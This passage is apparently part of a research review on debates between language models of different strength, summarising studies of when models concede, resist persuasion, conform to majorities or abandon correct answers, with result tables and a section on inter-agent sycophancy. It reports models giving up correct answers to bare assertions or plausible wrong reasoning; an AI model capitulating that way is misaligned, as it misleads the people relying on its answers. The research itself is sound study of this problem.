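Xiong and colleagues describe LLaMA as a bad debater that could not evaluate the other side's arguments and usually only declared that its own option was more plausible. It still prevailed in 40 percent of disagreements on e-CARE, although it was right in only 28 percent. If ChatGPT changed its answer after reading only a repeated claim, it capitulated, whichever answer was correct.

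A model may thus hold its ground because it judged the opposing argument weak or because it could not follow the argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation for an unexpected result with models that decide legal cases after reading arguments for both sides. A model that cannot tell which argument is stronger should find both equally convincing and change its decision less. This is still a hypothesis, although a further trial with arguments for only one side gave it some support.

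### Tests with later models

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. Two copies of one model debated one copy of a different model, which the paper calls the peer. All three answered independently, read one another's full responses and then answered again. The researchers recorded how often the two copies changed a wrong answer to a correct one when the peer had been right, and how often they changed a correct answer to a wrong one when the peer had been wrong.

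They ran three pairs in both directions, so that each model in a pair served as the peer. MATH-hard is a set of 262 difficult mathematics problems, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. In the table, the weaker model is the one with the lower accuracy on that task, and the figures are percentages after one exchange.

| Weaker and stronger model | Task | Wrong answers corrected: weaker | Wrong answers corrected: stronger | Correct answers lost: weaker | Correct answers lost: stronger |
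|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B and Gemma-3-12B | MATH-hard | 62.2 | 14.7 | 31.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama-8B and Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 78.5 | 36.9 | 84.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | MATH-hard | 83.3 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 7.5 |

In every pair, the weaker model moved towards the other's position far more readily than the stronger model did, whether that helped or did harm. Little of this came from models reconsidering on their own, since when the peer was also wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected only 14.0 percent of its wrong answers and Llama-8B only 2.3 percent.

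GPT-4.1 and Qwen-7B gave way much more often to correct answers than to incorrect ones, as one would hope if they were checking the working. But Llama-8B lost 84 percent of its correct answers when Qwen-7B was wrong, slightly more than the share of its errors that it corrected when Qwen-7B was right. Its accuracy still improved, because when only one of the two models was right, it was more often Qwen-7B. Many of Llama-8B's changes were probably capitulations as defined here, including some that happened to be correct, although the answers alone cannot prove it.

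Ability may not be the only reason for the difference, since some models may simply change their answers more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were only 3.5 points apart, and GPT-4.1 was also less stable when each model debated copies of itself, losing 8.8 percent of its correct answers compared with 1.5 percent for Gemini.

A wider gap between the models did not reliably make the weaker one more receptive. Nilayam and colleagues found no significant relation, across nine combinations of models and tasks, between the size of the gap and the share of wrong answers that a model corrected. Llama-1B trailed Gemma-2B by 23 points on a sample of 100 questions, but corrected only 17.9 percent of its errors when Gemma-2B was right. Like LLaMA in 2023, it may have been too weak to use what it read, although it lost 41.2 percent of its correct answers when Gemma-2B was wrong.

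The experimenters also paired Qwen-7B with stronger peers. With Gemma-3-12B, which was 9 points ahead, Qwen-7B corrected 62.2 percent of its errors when the peer was right. With GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points ahead, it corrected 60.4 percent. Its gain in accuracy over what copies of itself achieved nevertheless rose from 7.9 to 16.9 points, because GPT-OSS-120B was right more often than Gemma-3-12B when Qwen-7B was wrong.

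Nilayam and colleagues derive a rough rule from such results. The weaker model's gain is proportional to the gap in accuracy multiplied by the share of errors it corrects when the peer is right. Across the nine combinations, this product accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in gains, and the gap alone for 77.6 percent. The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the share of corrected errors is itself part of the gain, as they acknowledge. The gap alone also accounts for 99.3 percent of the variation when the small run with Llama-1B is left out.

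In the debates run by Xu and colleagues, each additional point of difference in accuracy raised the stronger model's share of victories by 0.9 points when it spoke last and by about half a point when it spoke first. This is compatible with the previous finding, because the stronger model is right in a larger share of the disagreements as the gap widens. A weaker model that gives way more often to correct answers than to incorrect ones will then concede more often overall, even if it becomes no more receptive to either. Qwen-7B gave way to Gemma-3-12B in about 53 percent of the cases in which exactly one of them was right, and to GPT-OSS-120B in about 58 percent (calculated from the published rates).

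In both of these studies, the stronger model often prevailed against two copies of the weaker one. This is a harder task than GPT-4 faced in FORD's debates with ChatGPT, and it shows that weaker models do not simply follow the majority. Being outnumbered still matters, however. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, when debaters started out in a group with a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini overcame the wrong consensus in 34.4 and 30.0 percent of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 percent.

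Two other studies give similar but less detailed evidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. DeepSeek-R1 started with the lower score, accepted its opponent's answer more often and gained more from the debate. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) measured the proportion of answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse after one round of debate about mathematics. This proportion was higher for weaker models than for stronger ones, and mixed pairs fell in between.

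The later evidence is less clear about whether a pair can outperform its stronger member. In five settings where Nilayam and colleagues tracked every round, the group's majority answer never scored higher than the peer's best round, a ceiling similar to the one Xiong and colleagues saw. But in the debates of Xu and colleagues, the stronger models averaged 62.3 percent alone, while the groups reached 68.8 percent when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4 percent when it spoke last. Part of this gain may come from the extra rounds of reasoning, which could have helped the stronger model even without opponents. In other mixed groups, such as those of Wynn and colleagues, the weaker members lowered accuracy.

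The basic pattern has therefore held with models from 2025, but none of these experiments pairs a small model with a leading model from 2026.

### Persuasion between models of different sizes

In a debate, a stronger model may win because it persuades better or because it is harder to persuade. Persuasion experiments separate these two abilities by having one model argue for a position while the other only listens.

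Stronger models do seem to persuade better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), listeners rated their support for a claim on a seven-point scale before and after hearing an argument. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o shifted these ratings significantly more than other models did. But the listener may matter more than the speaker. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight models as both persuaders and listeners on moral dilemmas, and found that they differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, were the most easily persuaded.

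Some small models give way almost immediately. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5 percent of belief changes in Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of six models, came after the first persuasive message. GPT-4o mini resisted best overall. Yet *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that Qwen-1.5-1.8B, which is smaller still, hardly changed its views, whichever model tried to persuade it. Such a model would dominate many debates whether or not it was right.

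*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compared models with and without an explicit thinking phase before the answer. Thinking made a model more resistant to misleading messages, and its own messages were more persuasive when the other model could see the thinking. A debater that thinks before answering could therefore prevail over one of the same size that doesn't.

A model that resists persuasion better than others may still give way often. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) challenged nine models three times in a row on questions from MMLU-Pro. Weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B remained easier to persuade in the later turns. But even GPT-4o, the most resistant model in this test, kept its correct answer in only 27.3 percent of cases after three misleading messages.

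## When the stronger model gives way

A stronger model concedes less often than a weaker one, but its concessions determine whether a debate between the two is more accurate than the stronger model alone. Suppose every disagreement ends with both models on one of the two initial answers. When the weaker model concedes, the pair gives the answer the stronger model would have given alone. The pair's accuracy can therefore differ from the stronger model's only when the stronger model concedes, and it is higher only if more of those concessions are helpful than harmful.

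In Xiong and colleagues' e-CARE debates, GPT-4 conceded to ChatGPT on only about 1 percent of all questions. The pair scored the same as GPT-4 alone, so these concessions must have corrected about as many wrong answers as they introduced.

### Giving up a correct answer

In 2023, ChatGPT often abandoned a correct answer when an opponent argued for a wrong one. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) tested this in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* with problems that ChatGPT had already solved. They had ChatGPT write a flawed solution to each problem and gave it to a second copy of the model, which played the opponent. They told both copies to decide on the correct answer together. The copies presented their solutions, then discussed them for two rounds. The experimenters counted a failure if the copies agreed on a wrong answer.

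Each problem went through two conversations, with a different side speaking first in each. At least one of the two failed for 41.6 percent of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, 22.8 percent of the commonsense questions in StrategyQA, and 79.2 percent of the logic problems in PrOntoQA. GPT-4 failed less often, but still at a considerable rate.

Low confidence explains only a little of this. To estimate ChatGPT's confidence, Wang and colleagues sampled nine more solutions to each problem. ChatGPT still failed on 35.1 percent of the GSM8K problems for which all nine were correct. They also asked it beforehand whether the opponent's solution was right. It rejected 64 percent of the flawed GSM8K solutions, but then failed on 37.4 percent of the problems whose solutions it had rejected.

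ChatGPT plainly capitulated in half of the 30 failed GSM8K conversations that the researchers read, apologising for its mistake and adopting the opponent's answer. In another 30 percent, it objected to something unimportant, such as the rounding of the final number, and missed the serious error. In the rest, it misunderstood what the opponent had written.

Although the opponent was the same model, the setup reproduces a situation in which a stronger model is right and faces a weaker model's mistake. The results describe ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and later models may behave differently.

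GPT-4o, released a year later, was still easy to mislead on questions of knowledge. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, it gave up 51.1 percent of its initially correct MMLU-Pro answers after three misleading messages. Its final accuracy on all questions, including those it had wrong from the start, was 27.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to sway, whether the message was misleading or correct. It gave up 96.7 percent of its initially correct answers and accepted 98.7 percent of valid corrections, compared with 85.3 percent for GPT-4o.

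Evidence also affected the models differently. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave up 32.2 percent of their correct answers, averaged over two datasets, when the messages only repeated the wrong answer, and 40.9 percent when the messages added evidence for it. Seven smaller open models gave up about three quarters in both cases. This may mean that the stronger models respond to the content of an argument, so a well-made false argument can mislead them where a bare assertion would not.

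### Mixed groups and their votes

Wynn and colleagues tested whether weaker models make stronger ones perform worse in open-answer debate. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B debate in groups of three for two rounds, using 100 questions per task and five random seeds. GPT-4o mini was the strongest model on all three tasks. On MMLU, it scored 82.6 percent when answering alone, compared with 55.6 percent for Llama and 34.0 percent for Mistral.

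The table compares the scores, in percent, of a majority vote on the initial answers and a majority vote after the debate. A dagger marks a change larger than twice its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
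| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 † |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 † | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 † |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 † | 82.6 → 75.8 † |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 † | 61.0 → 64.8 |

The daggers are only a rough guide, because the test is too strict in treating votes from the same debates as separate samples and too lenient in relying on only five seeds. Six of the 21 changes pass, four falls and two rises. On MMLU, the seven-point fall for one GPT-4o mini with two Mistrals passes narrowly. The two-point fall for two GPT-4o minis with one Mistral and the 5.6-point rise for the group with one of each are both well within the error.

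Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can lower accuracy even when the stronger models are in the majority. The evidence for GPT-4o mini is weak. Accuracy fell in five of the six results for groups with two copies of it, but none of these falls is larger than its error. The evidence is clearer for groups of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 8.2 points on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. However, groups of three Llamas also lost 3.8 and 3.4 points on these tasks, so Mistral may not account for the whole loss.

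Groups with only one GPT-4o mini always scored lower than GPT-4o mini alone, both before and after the debate. Most of that loss came from the voting. On MMLU, adding two Mistrals and taking a vote reduced accuracy from 82.6 to 65.8 percent before any model had read another's reasoning. The debate then reduced it by another seven points.

Those seven points do not show that GPT-4o mini gave way. Suppose GPT-4o mini and one Mistral choose the correct option, C, while the other Mistral chooses A, so the group's answer is C. If the first Mistral then switches to A, the group's answer becomes A, even though GPT-4o mini still chooses C.

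Three-way splits make the problem worse. Mistral alone answered 34.2 percent of GSM8K questions correctly, so at least one of two Mistrals could be right on at most 68.4 percent. A correct majority requires at least one correct Mistral, yet the group of one GPT-4o mini and two Mistrals scored 90.2 percent before the debate. The three models probably often gave three different answers, and the vote-counting procedure selected GPT-4o mini's. If the two Mistrals then agree on a wrong answer during the debate, the group gets the question wrong even if GPT-4o mini keeps its answer.

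The handling of splits may also have affected the group with one of each model. Before the debate it scored 57.8 percent on MMLU, eight points lower than the group with two Mistrals, even though Llama is more accurate than the Mistral it replaced. Its later rise to 63.4 percent thus started from a surprisingly low score.

The result of a vote also doesn't always show whether a model conceded. If both Mistrals start with the same wrong answer, GPT-4o mini can switch to it without changing the result. The groups with two GPT-4o minis are more informative, because when both start with the correct answer, a wrong majority at the end means at least one of them abandoned it. But the changes in those groups were too small to interpret.

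In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, Qwen3-4B reached the right verdict 87.81 percent of the time when judging alone. The best mixed group, in which it debated with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, reached 84.52 percent. *SLMJury* attributes the drop to weaker models corrupting the stronger one's judgments, though they may have outvoted it in some cases. Debates among three copies of Qwen3-4B give more direct evidence of models giving way. When the copies disagreed at the start, wrong arguments swayed a correct copy in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

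### Which answers changed

Wynn and colleagues also tracked each model's answers from round to round. Most models that started with a wrong answer did not correct it. More answers changed from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. Some models that kept their correct answers in the first round of debate gave them up in the second.

These figures are counts, and a strong model starts with more correct answers than wrong ones, so its accuracy can fall even if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a correct one.

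Harmful flips do not always outnumber helpful ones. In *CRAwDAD*, debate was far more likely to correct a wrong answer than to turn a correct one wrong.

In the three-model debates of Wynn and colleagues, a model was more likely to abandon a correct answer the fewer peers agreed with it. A strong model among weaker ones is often the only one with the correct answer. On MMLU, two Mistrals could have been right on at most 68 percent of the questions between them, so GPT-4o mini must have been the only correct model on at least about 15 percent. By contrast, in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, debaters that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97 percent of the time.

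This does not prove that isolation caused the flips. Questions that both peers get wrong tend to be harder, and the remaining model may already have been less sure of its answer. The tendency also varied a good deal between models and tasks. On GSM8K, the strongest model (GPT-4o mini) and the weakest (Mistral) both abandoned correct answers much less often than Llama, so ability alone does not predict which model will keep a correct answer.

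### Who speaks first

When only two models debate, the stronger one can't be outnumbered. But in the Llama pair tested by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the 8B model often persuaded the 70B model, even though the larger model was more likely to be right. The team performed like whichever model answered first.

The benchmark for concessions that ignore the truth shows how much the order can matter. Let f be the share of disagreements in which the first speaker prevails, regardless of who is right. Swapping the order then changes the team's accuracy by

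(2f − 1)(s − w),

where s and w are again the shares of questions that only the stronger and only the weaker model answers correctly. The difference s − w is simply the gap between the two models' accuracies alone. If f is 0.5, the order makes no difference. If f is 1, the second speaker always gives in, and the team scores exactly what the first speaker would have scored alone. The Llama pair came close to this second case.

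In the larger test by Xu and colleagues, speaking last reduced the stronger model's share of victories by 21 percentage points, and by less when the capability gap between the debaters was wide. Alone, the weaker models averaged 41.3 percent accuracy and the stronger ones 62.3 percent. If the extra losses had been random, the group's accuracy should have fallen by about 21 percent of that difference, or 4.4 points. It fell by only 2.3 points, so the stronger model seems to have been wrong more often than usual in the disagreements it lost by speaking last. This estimate is rough because it applies a formula for two debaters to a group of three.

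Speaking first can be an advantage or a disadvantage. In the conversations that Wang and colleagues ran on GSM8K, ChatGPT gave up its correct answer 36.0 percent of the time when it spoke first and 12.3 percent of the time when its opponent did. As in FORD, both sides had prepared their answers in advance, so the first speaker was also the first to be challenged, which was probably a disadvantage on these problems. On PrOntoQA, however, ChatGPT's failure rate was lower when it spoke first (37.8 percent) than when it spoke second (63.2 percent). Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models read several finished opinions at once and were influenced more by those placed later. An experiment that uses only one speaking order may therefore overstate or understate how readily the stronger model yields.

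### Training a model to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to make models more selective about when they give way. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, starts with pairs of small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) that discuss questions with known answers. At each turn the models produce several possible replies, so one discussion branches into a tree.

The next step is to compare the replies by the answers they lead to. In the better reply, the model keeps a correct answer when its partner argues for a wrong one, and gives up a wrong answer when its partner argues for the correct one. Each comparison yields a preferred reply and a rejected one. The final step, preference optimisation, makes the model more likely to produce the preferred reply and less likely to produce the rejected one.

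The training set needs examples of the model resisting wrong challenges and examples of it accepting correct ones. If it contains only resistance, the model can always produce the preferred reply by rejecting whatever it reads, so it has no reason to examine the argument. A set with only acceptance rewards agreeing with every challenge. With both kinds, neither habit works, and the model has to find something that distinguishes good challenges from bad ones.

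Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the models on an equal mix of helpful and misleading persuasion. Training on resistance alone made models better at keeping correct answers but left them largely unable to accept corrections, and their overall score fell. Training on both resistance and acceptance gave the best overall accuracy. It also improved Llama-3.1-70B, although the training examples came from much smaller models.

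Balanced training also made the mixed teams more stable. The team of the 8B and 70B models performed well whichever model went first. When the models were trained on only resistance or only acceptance, the team's accuracy fell and its performance still depended on which model went first. The balanced team scored close to the 70B model alone, so the training removed most of the harm done by the weaker partner, but this is not evidence that the larger model gained much from having a partner.

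*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* later tested different training data, with more mixed results. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which a scripted persuader challenged the model's answers three times. GPT-4o mini wrote the ideal replies, which refuted misleading messages and accepted corrections. Every turn produced two comparisons, one that favoured the ideal reply over Llama's own and one that favoured the correct answer afterwards. One version of the training used only the refutations, and the balanced version used both kinds of reply. The paper also tested a prompt that told the untrained model to be cautious and critical.

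Half the questions were used for training and the other half for testing. In SALAD-Bench, the model must pick the safe response to a sensitive question. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that Llama corrected after three valid messages and the percentage of correct answers that it gave up after three misleading ones.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro: corrected | MMLU-Pro: lost | SALAD-Bench: corrected | SALAD-Bench: lost |
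|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Untrained, cautious prompt | 98.6 | 94.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| Trained to resist | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Trained on both | 89.4 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 14.0 |

Training on resistance alone taught Llama to keep its answers whether or not they were correct. It lost almost none of its correct safety answers, but it also accepted only 1.2 percent of valid corrections.

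Balanced training worked well on the safety questions but poorly on the knowledge questions, where Llama still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers. This may be because the training taught Llama which responses were safe. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72.0 to 89.0 percent on SALAD-Bench but stayed at about 37 percent on MMLU-Pro. A model that knows the right answer can recognise a misleading message without analysing the argument, but the training helps much less if the model does not know enough to tell a valid correction from a false one.

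Neither experiment settles how much balanced training would help a strong model in a debate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested a mixed pair, but both models came from the same family. The later experiment used fixed messages and trained only a small model, the kind that usually concedes in a mixed debate.

### The cost of a rare concession

Evidence that stronger models sometimes give up correct answers does not contradict the evidence that weaker models usually yield. In the debates run by Nilayam and colleagues, for example, stronger models gave up correct answers to agree with a wrong peer, but much less often than weaker models did. However, the stronger model is right more often when the two disagree, so if it concedes carelessly, it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

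The size of this effect depends on the gap between the debaters. GPT-4o mini scored 48.6 points higher than Mistral on MMLU. Mistral could have been right while GPT-4o mini was wrong on at most 17.4 percent of the questions. At that maximum, GPT-4o mini would have been right while Mistral was wrong on 66 percent, or 3.8 times as many, and the ratio would be higher if Mistral's figure were smaller. If GPT-4o mini gave way regardless of which answer was right, it would lose at least 3.8 correct answers for every wrong one it corrected. To break even, it would have to be at least 3.8 times as likely to give way to a correct answer as to a wrong one.

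Some stronger models are that selective. The rates that Nilayam and colleagues published imply that Gemma-3-12B was 2.5 times as likely to correct an error when its peer was right as to abandon a correct answer when its peer was wrong. The ratio was 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.5 for Qwen-7B, which was the stronger model in its pair. A ratio of 2.5 would be more than enough against an opponent of nearly equal ability, but not for GPT-4o mini against Mistral.

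Xu and colleagues found similar results with personality prompts. When the stronger model spoke last, making it more agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points. This was the largest effect on accuracy of any agreeableness prompt they tried, and more than twice the drop expected from the model's loss of influence if its extra concessions had been random. Part of the drop may have come from the prompt making the model reason less well. Making the stronger model less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, to 68.1 percent.

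Accuracy was not highest, however, when the stronger model won most often. When Xu and colleagues made the stronger model less agreeable and the weaker ones more agreeable, the stronger model's share of victories rose from 68.4 to 71.4 percent, but accuracy fell by less than a point, to 67.2 percent. The drop may be chance, but it is what one would expect if the weaker models had been right in some of the disagreements they no longer won.

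## Why models change their answers

A debater may adopt its opponent's answer for at least five reasons. Its answers may vary each time it sees the same question. It may react simply to the fact that others disagree, or to the arguments they give. Training may have made it agreeable, or it may defer to an opponent it takes for an expert. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript which of these caused the change, so they try to separate them by changing one thing about a debate and keeping the rest the same.

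### Instability on a second look

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three conditions:

- alone, seeing only the question and its own previous answer
- with the answers that the other four copies had chosen
- with those answers and the reasoning behind them

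All three prompts asked a copy of GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer. Each condition started from the same first answer, so a change in one could not affect another. Across the 5,200 cases (five copies on 1,040 questions), GPT-4o changed its answer 37.0 percent of the time when it saw nothing from the other copies, 46.8 percent when it saw their answers, and 50.6 percent when it also saw their reasoning.

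The table sorts the cases by the least information that was enough to produce a change. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

| When GPT-4o changed its answer | Cases | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 54.7% |
| Only after seeing the others' answers, adopting one of them | 960 | 27.3% |
| Only after reading their reasoning, adopting one of their answers | 487 | 13.9% |
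| Other changes | 143 | 4.1% |

In the remaining 1,687 cases, GPT-4o kept its answer under all three conditions.

More than half of the changes therefore needed no debate, although this share is approximate. It could be too high because it includes cases in which GPT-4o changed its answer alone but would also have followed the others, or too low because each condition ran only once and a copy that kept its answer might have changed it in another run.

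The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when the prompt neutrally asked it to answer again, and 16.7 percent when the prompt asked it to reconsider. The rate also varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Qwen3-Plus's rate fell to 47.8 percent when it saw the other copies' answers, which may have helped it keep its own.

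When copies of GPT-4o reconsidered their answers alone, they corrected 727 wrong answers and abandoned 452 correct ones, and the accuracy of their majority vote over all 4,900 questions rose from 76.22 to 77.35 percent. When the copies also saw each other's answers and reasoning, the vote reached the same 77.35 percent, but the process used 57 percent more tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Comparing the vote only before and after debate would have attributed to debate a gain that the copies could have made alone.

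### The bare fact of disagreement

The 960 cases in the second row of the table are fairly pure examples of conformity. GPT-4o kept its answer when alone but switched after seeing only the letters that other copies had chosen. It did this in 29.3 percent of the cases in which its answer had been stable. The prompt did not mention a majority or suggest that the other copies were reliable.

Copies gave up correct answers much more often when fewer other copies agreed with them. A copy gave up a correct answer 68.4 percent of the time when no other copy shared it, and 6.3 percent of the time when three did. The questions in these cases may also have differed in difficulty, so Hao and colleagues ran a further test on 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For each question, they changed only the answers attributed to four peers. GPT-4o reached the correct answer 5.6 percent of the time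 when no peer gave it, 14.0 percent when one did, 61.2 percent when two did, and 89.2 percent when three did.

When one peer was correct and three were wrong, GPT-4o could see the correct option, but this helped less than it should have if the model had used its peers' answers mainly as suggestions to check. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer was also a poor predictor of which correct answers it would give up. A statistical model predicted these losses about as well from the peers' answers alone as from all the available information, and no better than chance from information unrelated to the peers.

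However, the copies did not follow the others blindly. After adjusting for the number of supporters, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 8.75 percentage points more likely to accept a correction than to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Majorities also influenced the model much less on questions it found easy. In 14,055 cases, GPT-4o was right at first, and then three peers backed a wrong answer while one backed the correct answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in only 4.1 percent of these cases, which were not limited to questions that had caused disagreement.

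Changing an answer because others disagree can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two options and every debater has a 60 percent chance of being right. If a model picks one option, two opponents pick the other, and all three make errors independently, the opponents' answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct. But if the opponents are copies that always make the same mistakes, their two votes provide only as much evidence as one, and each option is equally likely to be correct. A model that counts the votes of copies as independent evidence will give in too easily.

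Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu derive a related result in their 2024 paper *Multi-LLM Debate*. They assume that a model infers an underlying concept from the question and the responses it reads, and that its next response depends on them only through that concept. When many responses point to the same concept, they can together influence the model more than the question does. Debate among similar models then settles on the majority's opinion, and is likely to settle on a misconception if the majority shares one from its training data. The result explains how a group could converge even if no model is polite or persuasive. It is less informative about two models of very different ability, because it depends on the models or their responses being similar.

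### The content of the argument

In the 487 cases in the third row of the table, GPT-4o resisted the others' answers but gave way once it could read their reasoning. It corrected a wrong answer in 146 of these cases, gave up a correct one in 166, and moved from one wrong answer to another in 175. In these cases, the arguments misled GPT-4o about as often as they helped it.

Hao and colleagues presented the same wrong answers in four ways to test what makes an argument change a model's answer. A single peer gave either the answer alone, an assertion that it was correct, a generic text in its favour, or a plausible but wrong line of reasoning about the question. One generic text included the claim that "This option fits the overall context of the question" but never discussed the question. One of the plausible texts correctly explained one property of a standard model of volatility in financial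 markets, then wrongly attributed another property to it.

The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

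All three models gave way most often to reasoning about the question. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to give way than a simple assertion did, which suggests that something resembling an argument was enough to sway it. The same text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to give way, perhaps because it showed how little the peer had to say. Length alone may explain some of the longer texts' effect, since the four versions differed in length.

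These percentages do not apply to ordinary debates. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to abandon a correct answer after reading other copies' reasoning. The prompt also presented the correct answer as GPT-4o's previous answer, which was true in only 253 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally given the answer that the peer proposed, so accepting it meant returning to its first choice. The peer still had a strong influence. In a similar run of 500 cases, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8.2 percent of the time when reconsidering alone and 63.6 percent of the time when one peer merely stated it.

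In a smaller follow-up, Hao and colleagues picked 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept the correct answer after seeing a bare wrong one. When they reran these cases with somewhat different prompts and texts, GPT-4o switched to the bare wrong answer 45.5 percent of the time. A single refusal to switch is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse again.

### Debate compared with revising alone

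In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether models benefit from reading relevant arguments. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In one comparison the copies revised alone, and in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding anything about the question.

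GSM-Hard contains word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each team's final vote.

| Task | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
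| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate always scored below revising alone, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute its poor results to three pathways, which they call sycophantic conformity, contextual fragility and consensus collapse, but the evidence for them is uneven.

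Sycophantic conformity means that a copy drops its own reasoning and adopts the most common answer. The reported rates reach 85.5 percent, but they appear to include every copy whose answer matches the most common one, even if it held that answer all along. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, the rate was 97.4 percent in a round in which only 2.2 percent of the copies changed their answers. The size of the largest group of agreeing copies is better evidence. On GSM-Hard, an average of 67.6 percent of the Llama copies agreed on one answer after a debate, compared with 46.5 percent after revising alone. Debating with peers increased agreement, but these figures alone do not show whether the copies were swayed by their peers' arguments or by how many peers gave the same answer.

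Contextual fragility means that extra text disrupts a model's own reasoning. The clearest example is Ministral on GSM-Hard. In the last round of debate, its copies changed 70.0 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones, yet they agreed with one another less than they did after revising alone, so many must have switched to different wrong answers instead of joining a majority. Compared with revising alone, unrelated reasoning lowered the team's accuracy by 17 points, while debate lowered it by 27.6. More than half of debate's damage may therefore have come from having other text in the prompt, regardless of its content. Qwen was much steadier on the same task, with its copies losing 6.9 percent of their correct answers in debate and 6.2 percent when revising alone.

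Consensus collapse means that some copies have the right answer but the vote goes against them. After debating MMLU-Hard questions, at least one Llama copy was right 69.3 percent of the time, but the vote was right only 45.0 percent of the time. Debate does seem to narrow the range of answers in a group, but this gap of about 24 points does not show that copies with good reasons gave way to copies without them. The gap was even larger, at about 42 points, when the copies revised alone. With ten copies and four options, at least one copy will often be right by luck, and a vote cannot identify which one.

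### Trained agreeableness

Training on human preferences is widely thought to make models too agreeable towards their users. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extend this idea of sycophancy to models that debate one another. They define it as excessive agreement with another agent, in which a model puts harmony ahead of its own task in the debate. A debater's task is to keep accurate positions when others disagree, so changing its answer is not sycophantic in itself.

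The formula for the Negative Agreement Rate, their measure of abandoned correct answers, works with the state of the whole group:

NAR covers rounds that start with the debaters disagreeing and at least one of them correct. It is the fraction of those rounds that end with no debater correct.

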